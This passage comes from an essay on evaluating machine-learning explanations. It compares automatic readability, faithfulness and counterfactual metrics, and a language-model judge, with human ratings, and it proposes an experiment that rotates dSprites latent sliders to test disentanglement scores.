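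They are right that a person can understand a model perfectly and gain nothing, because that person would have decided correctly anyway. A quiz about meals also differs from a dietician's work. But the argument that opened this inquiry ends with a claim about explanations that people will use, and researchers cannot test that claim with models already known to be clear. They need those models to check that a task detects understanding, and then need a realistic decision to find out whether the understanding is useful.

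### Comparing automatic measures with people's ratings

Measures designed for concept-based explanations have had a more thorough test. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, tested these measures on 200 concepts from a small language model, half single neurons and half sparse autoencoder features. Their main readability measure collects the words most closely associated with a concept, turns each word into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. One version uses words in the input that activate the concept, and another uses words the concept makes the model more likely to output. Their faithfulness measures change the concept inside the model and record how much the output changes.

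They first required each measure to have a reliability of at least 0.9, both when the measurement was repeated and when it used different batches of text. Four measures failed, including automated scoring, whose results varied too much between runs.

Three people then rated the words for each concept from 1 to 5. Their ratings agreed well, with average Kendall rank correlations of 0.77 for input words and 0.75 for output words. The remaining figures are Spearman correlations, which are usually higher than Kendall's. The similarity measure had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ratings for input words and 0.80 for output words. Automated scoring had a correlation of 0.67 for input words but only 0.12 for output words.

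These are strong results for a measure of how readable word lists are. But the raters saw much the same words that the measure compares, and nobody had to predict or correct the model. The agreement therefore shows that people find lists of similar words readable, not that they understand the model.

The study also found that measures of readability correlated only weakly with measures of faithfulness (0.0 to 0.3), so a readable concept was hardly more likely than an unreadable one to strongly affect the output. The faithfulness measures agreed only moderately with one another, with an average correlation of about 0.5.

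Results for other kinds of explanation are less encouraging. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for a model to give a different answer, for example that a mushroom would count as edible if it smelled different. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven common metrics with the ratings that 167 people gave to 85 counterfactual explanations. The explanations were about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and each received about 24 sets of ratings for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail.

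Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating (r = 0.31). This metric compares how close the altered example lies to its new class and to the nearest other class. The other six metrics had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1. The direction of the relationship could also change with the subject. As the changed properties became more varied, ratings tended to fall for mushrooms but rise for obesity. Most models that predicted ratings from several metrics did worse than guessing the average rating every time.

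Noise in the ratings explains some of this weakness. If their reliability were 0.5, a correlation of 0.31 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.43, which is still too low for the metric to replace people. The sign of the correlations is also uncertain. On the rating scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. If they didn't reverse it, people gave worse ratings to explanations with higher trust scores.

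A language model can also judge explanations. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used one in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* to score written explanations of image classifications on nine criteria. Three researchers scored a sample of 192 explanations, with two researchers rating each explanation.

| Criterion | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Mentions all the important concepts in the image | 0.74 |
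| Is easy to read | 0.73 |
| Follows the instructions | 0.73 |
| Highlights what distinguishes the class | 0.66 |
| Is logically coherent | 0.62 |
| Is specific | 0.61 |
| Is concise | 0.50 |
| Makes no false claims about the image | 0.38 |
| Counts concepts correctly | 0.23 |

The judge passed the researchers' threshold of 0.60 on six of the nine criteria. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute the low correlations for conciseness and false claims to nearly all explanations scoring close to 5, which left little to rank. That is plausible, but it also means that the sample could not show whether the judge is good at spotting false claims, one of its most important tasks. None of the criteria covers whether a reader learned anything about the classifier.

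### A clear explanation of the wrong thing

Replacing the scores with human ratings would not solve the problem, because people can rate an explanation highly without knowing whether it is true. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) treats clarity and faithfulness as separate requirements, because people are unlikely to use an explanation they can't follow and may be misled by an unfaithful one. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when shown misleading explanations than when shown truthful ones that revealed the bias.

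A concept can be easy to understand but irrelevant to a classifier's output. Suppose the jack-o'-lantern classifier's representation has one dimension, d, for darkness and another, c, for a carved face. If the jack-o'-lantern score is 2d, the carved face has no effect on it. People would still find c clear, because every picture that activates it shows a carved face, and D would be 1 on a test set where the two properties vary independently.

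Suppose an analyst has only photographs in which carved faces appear at night and every other object appears in daylight. Then c always equals d, so c correlates perfectly with the score. A method that selects concepts by correlation could list "carved face" as the reason for the classification. A user who believed this would wrongly expect a high score for a carved pumpkin in daylight, which gets 0, and a low score for a traffic light at night, which gets 2.

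Removing the concept exposes the mistake. If v is the concept's direction and h the representation, Li and colleagues make the smallest change that reduces the concept's activity to zero:

h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v.

A carved pumpkin at night is represented by h = (1, 1) and has a score of 2. Removing the carved face, v = (0, 1), leaves (1, 0), and the score is still 2. Removing darkness leaves (0, 1), and the score drops to 0.

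This test can go wrong if the concept's direction is mixed with another concept. If most of the example pictures of carved faces were taken in the dark, an analyst who fits the direction to them might get v = (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction from (1, 1) leaves (0.16, −0.12), and the score falls from 2 to 0.32. The "carved face" now seems responsible for 84% of the score, although the whole effect comes from darkness. Separating concepts is therefore useful for checking faithfulness, even if it makes little difference to how clear people find them.

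### A study that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would need many models with different degrees of disentanglement but the same reconstruction error. One way to get them is to rotate the two position sliders of the dSprites ground-truth model by various angles, not just 45°. The images stay the same, but the scores change at very different rates, as the table shows for D with a linear probe and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

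| Rotation | D | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5° | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 10° | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 20° | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| 45° | 0.00 | 0.71 |

D is the better guide to people's understanding if they already struggle at 10°, and the MCC is better if they manage well until the angle is much larger. The same sliders could show whether modest improvements matter. Raising D from 0.50 to 0.64, about the gain Leemann and colleagues reported for their score, corresponds to reducing the rotation from about 7° to about 4°, which users might not notice.

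The two position coordinates are unusually easy to mix, so the experiment should also rotate less natural pairs, such as size and horizontal position. It should include trained networks too. Because seeds and settings affect the scores so much, researchers could train several hundred autoencoders and select those with similar reconstruction errors but widely different values of D.

Researchers could control for trial and error by having a program attempt the same questions, moving one slider at a time to its best position. If people do worse only with the models that also slow the program down, the entangled sliders may just be harder to search. People should also predict the output of a simple classifier built on the same dimensions, before and after one dimension changes. If the researchers write the classifier's formula themselves, they know which explanation is faithful and which answers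 are correct. A comparison group should see only ordinary examples with the classifier's outputs, since that baseline beat concept-based explanations in the study by Sixt and colleagues. Some participants should also make a realistic decision in which they can ignore the explanation.

The number of models matters more than the number of people per model, because each model provides only one value of D. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between D and understanding with 80% probability takes about 30 models. If the measure of understanding has a reliability of 0.6, the same relationship would appear as a correlation of 0.39, and the study would need about 50 models. With 15 people per model and three models per person, as in the experiments on shapes and curves by Ross and colleagues, 50 models would require 250 participants, slightly more than the 240 in the main study by Sixt and colleagues.

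The researchers should publish their predictions beforehand, including which score they expect to do best and how much it should add once they account for reconstruction error and the program's results. They should also commit to treating poor performance with disentangled models as evidence against the premise, not as a reason to discard the task. The metrics for counterfactual explanations behaved differently on the mushroom and obesity datasets, so the last step should be to predict people's results on a dataset that wasn't used to choose the score. If D passed that test, researchers could reasonably use it to screen similar models and test only the most promising ones with people.
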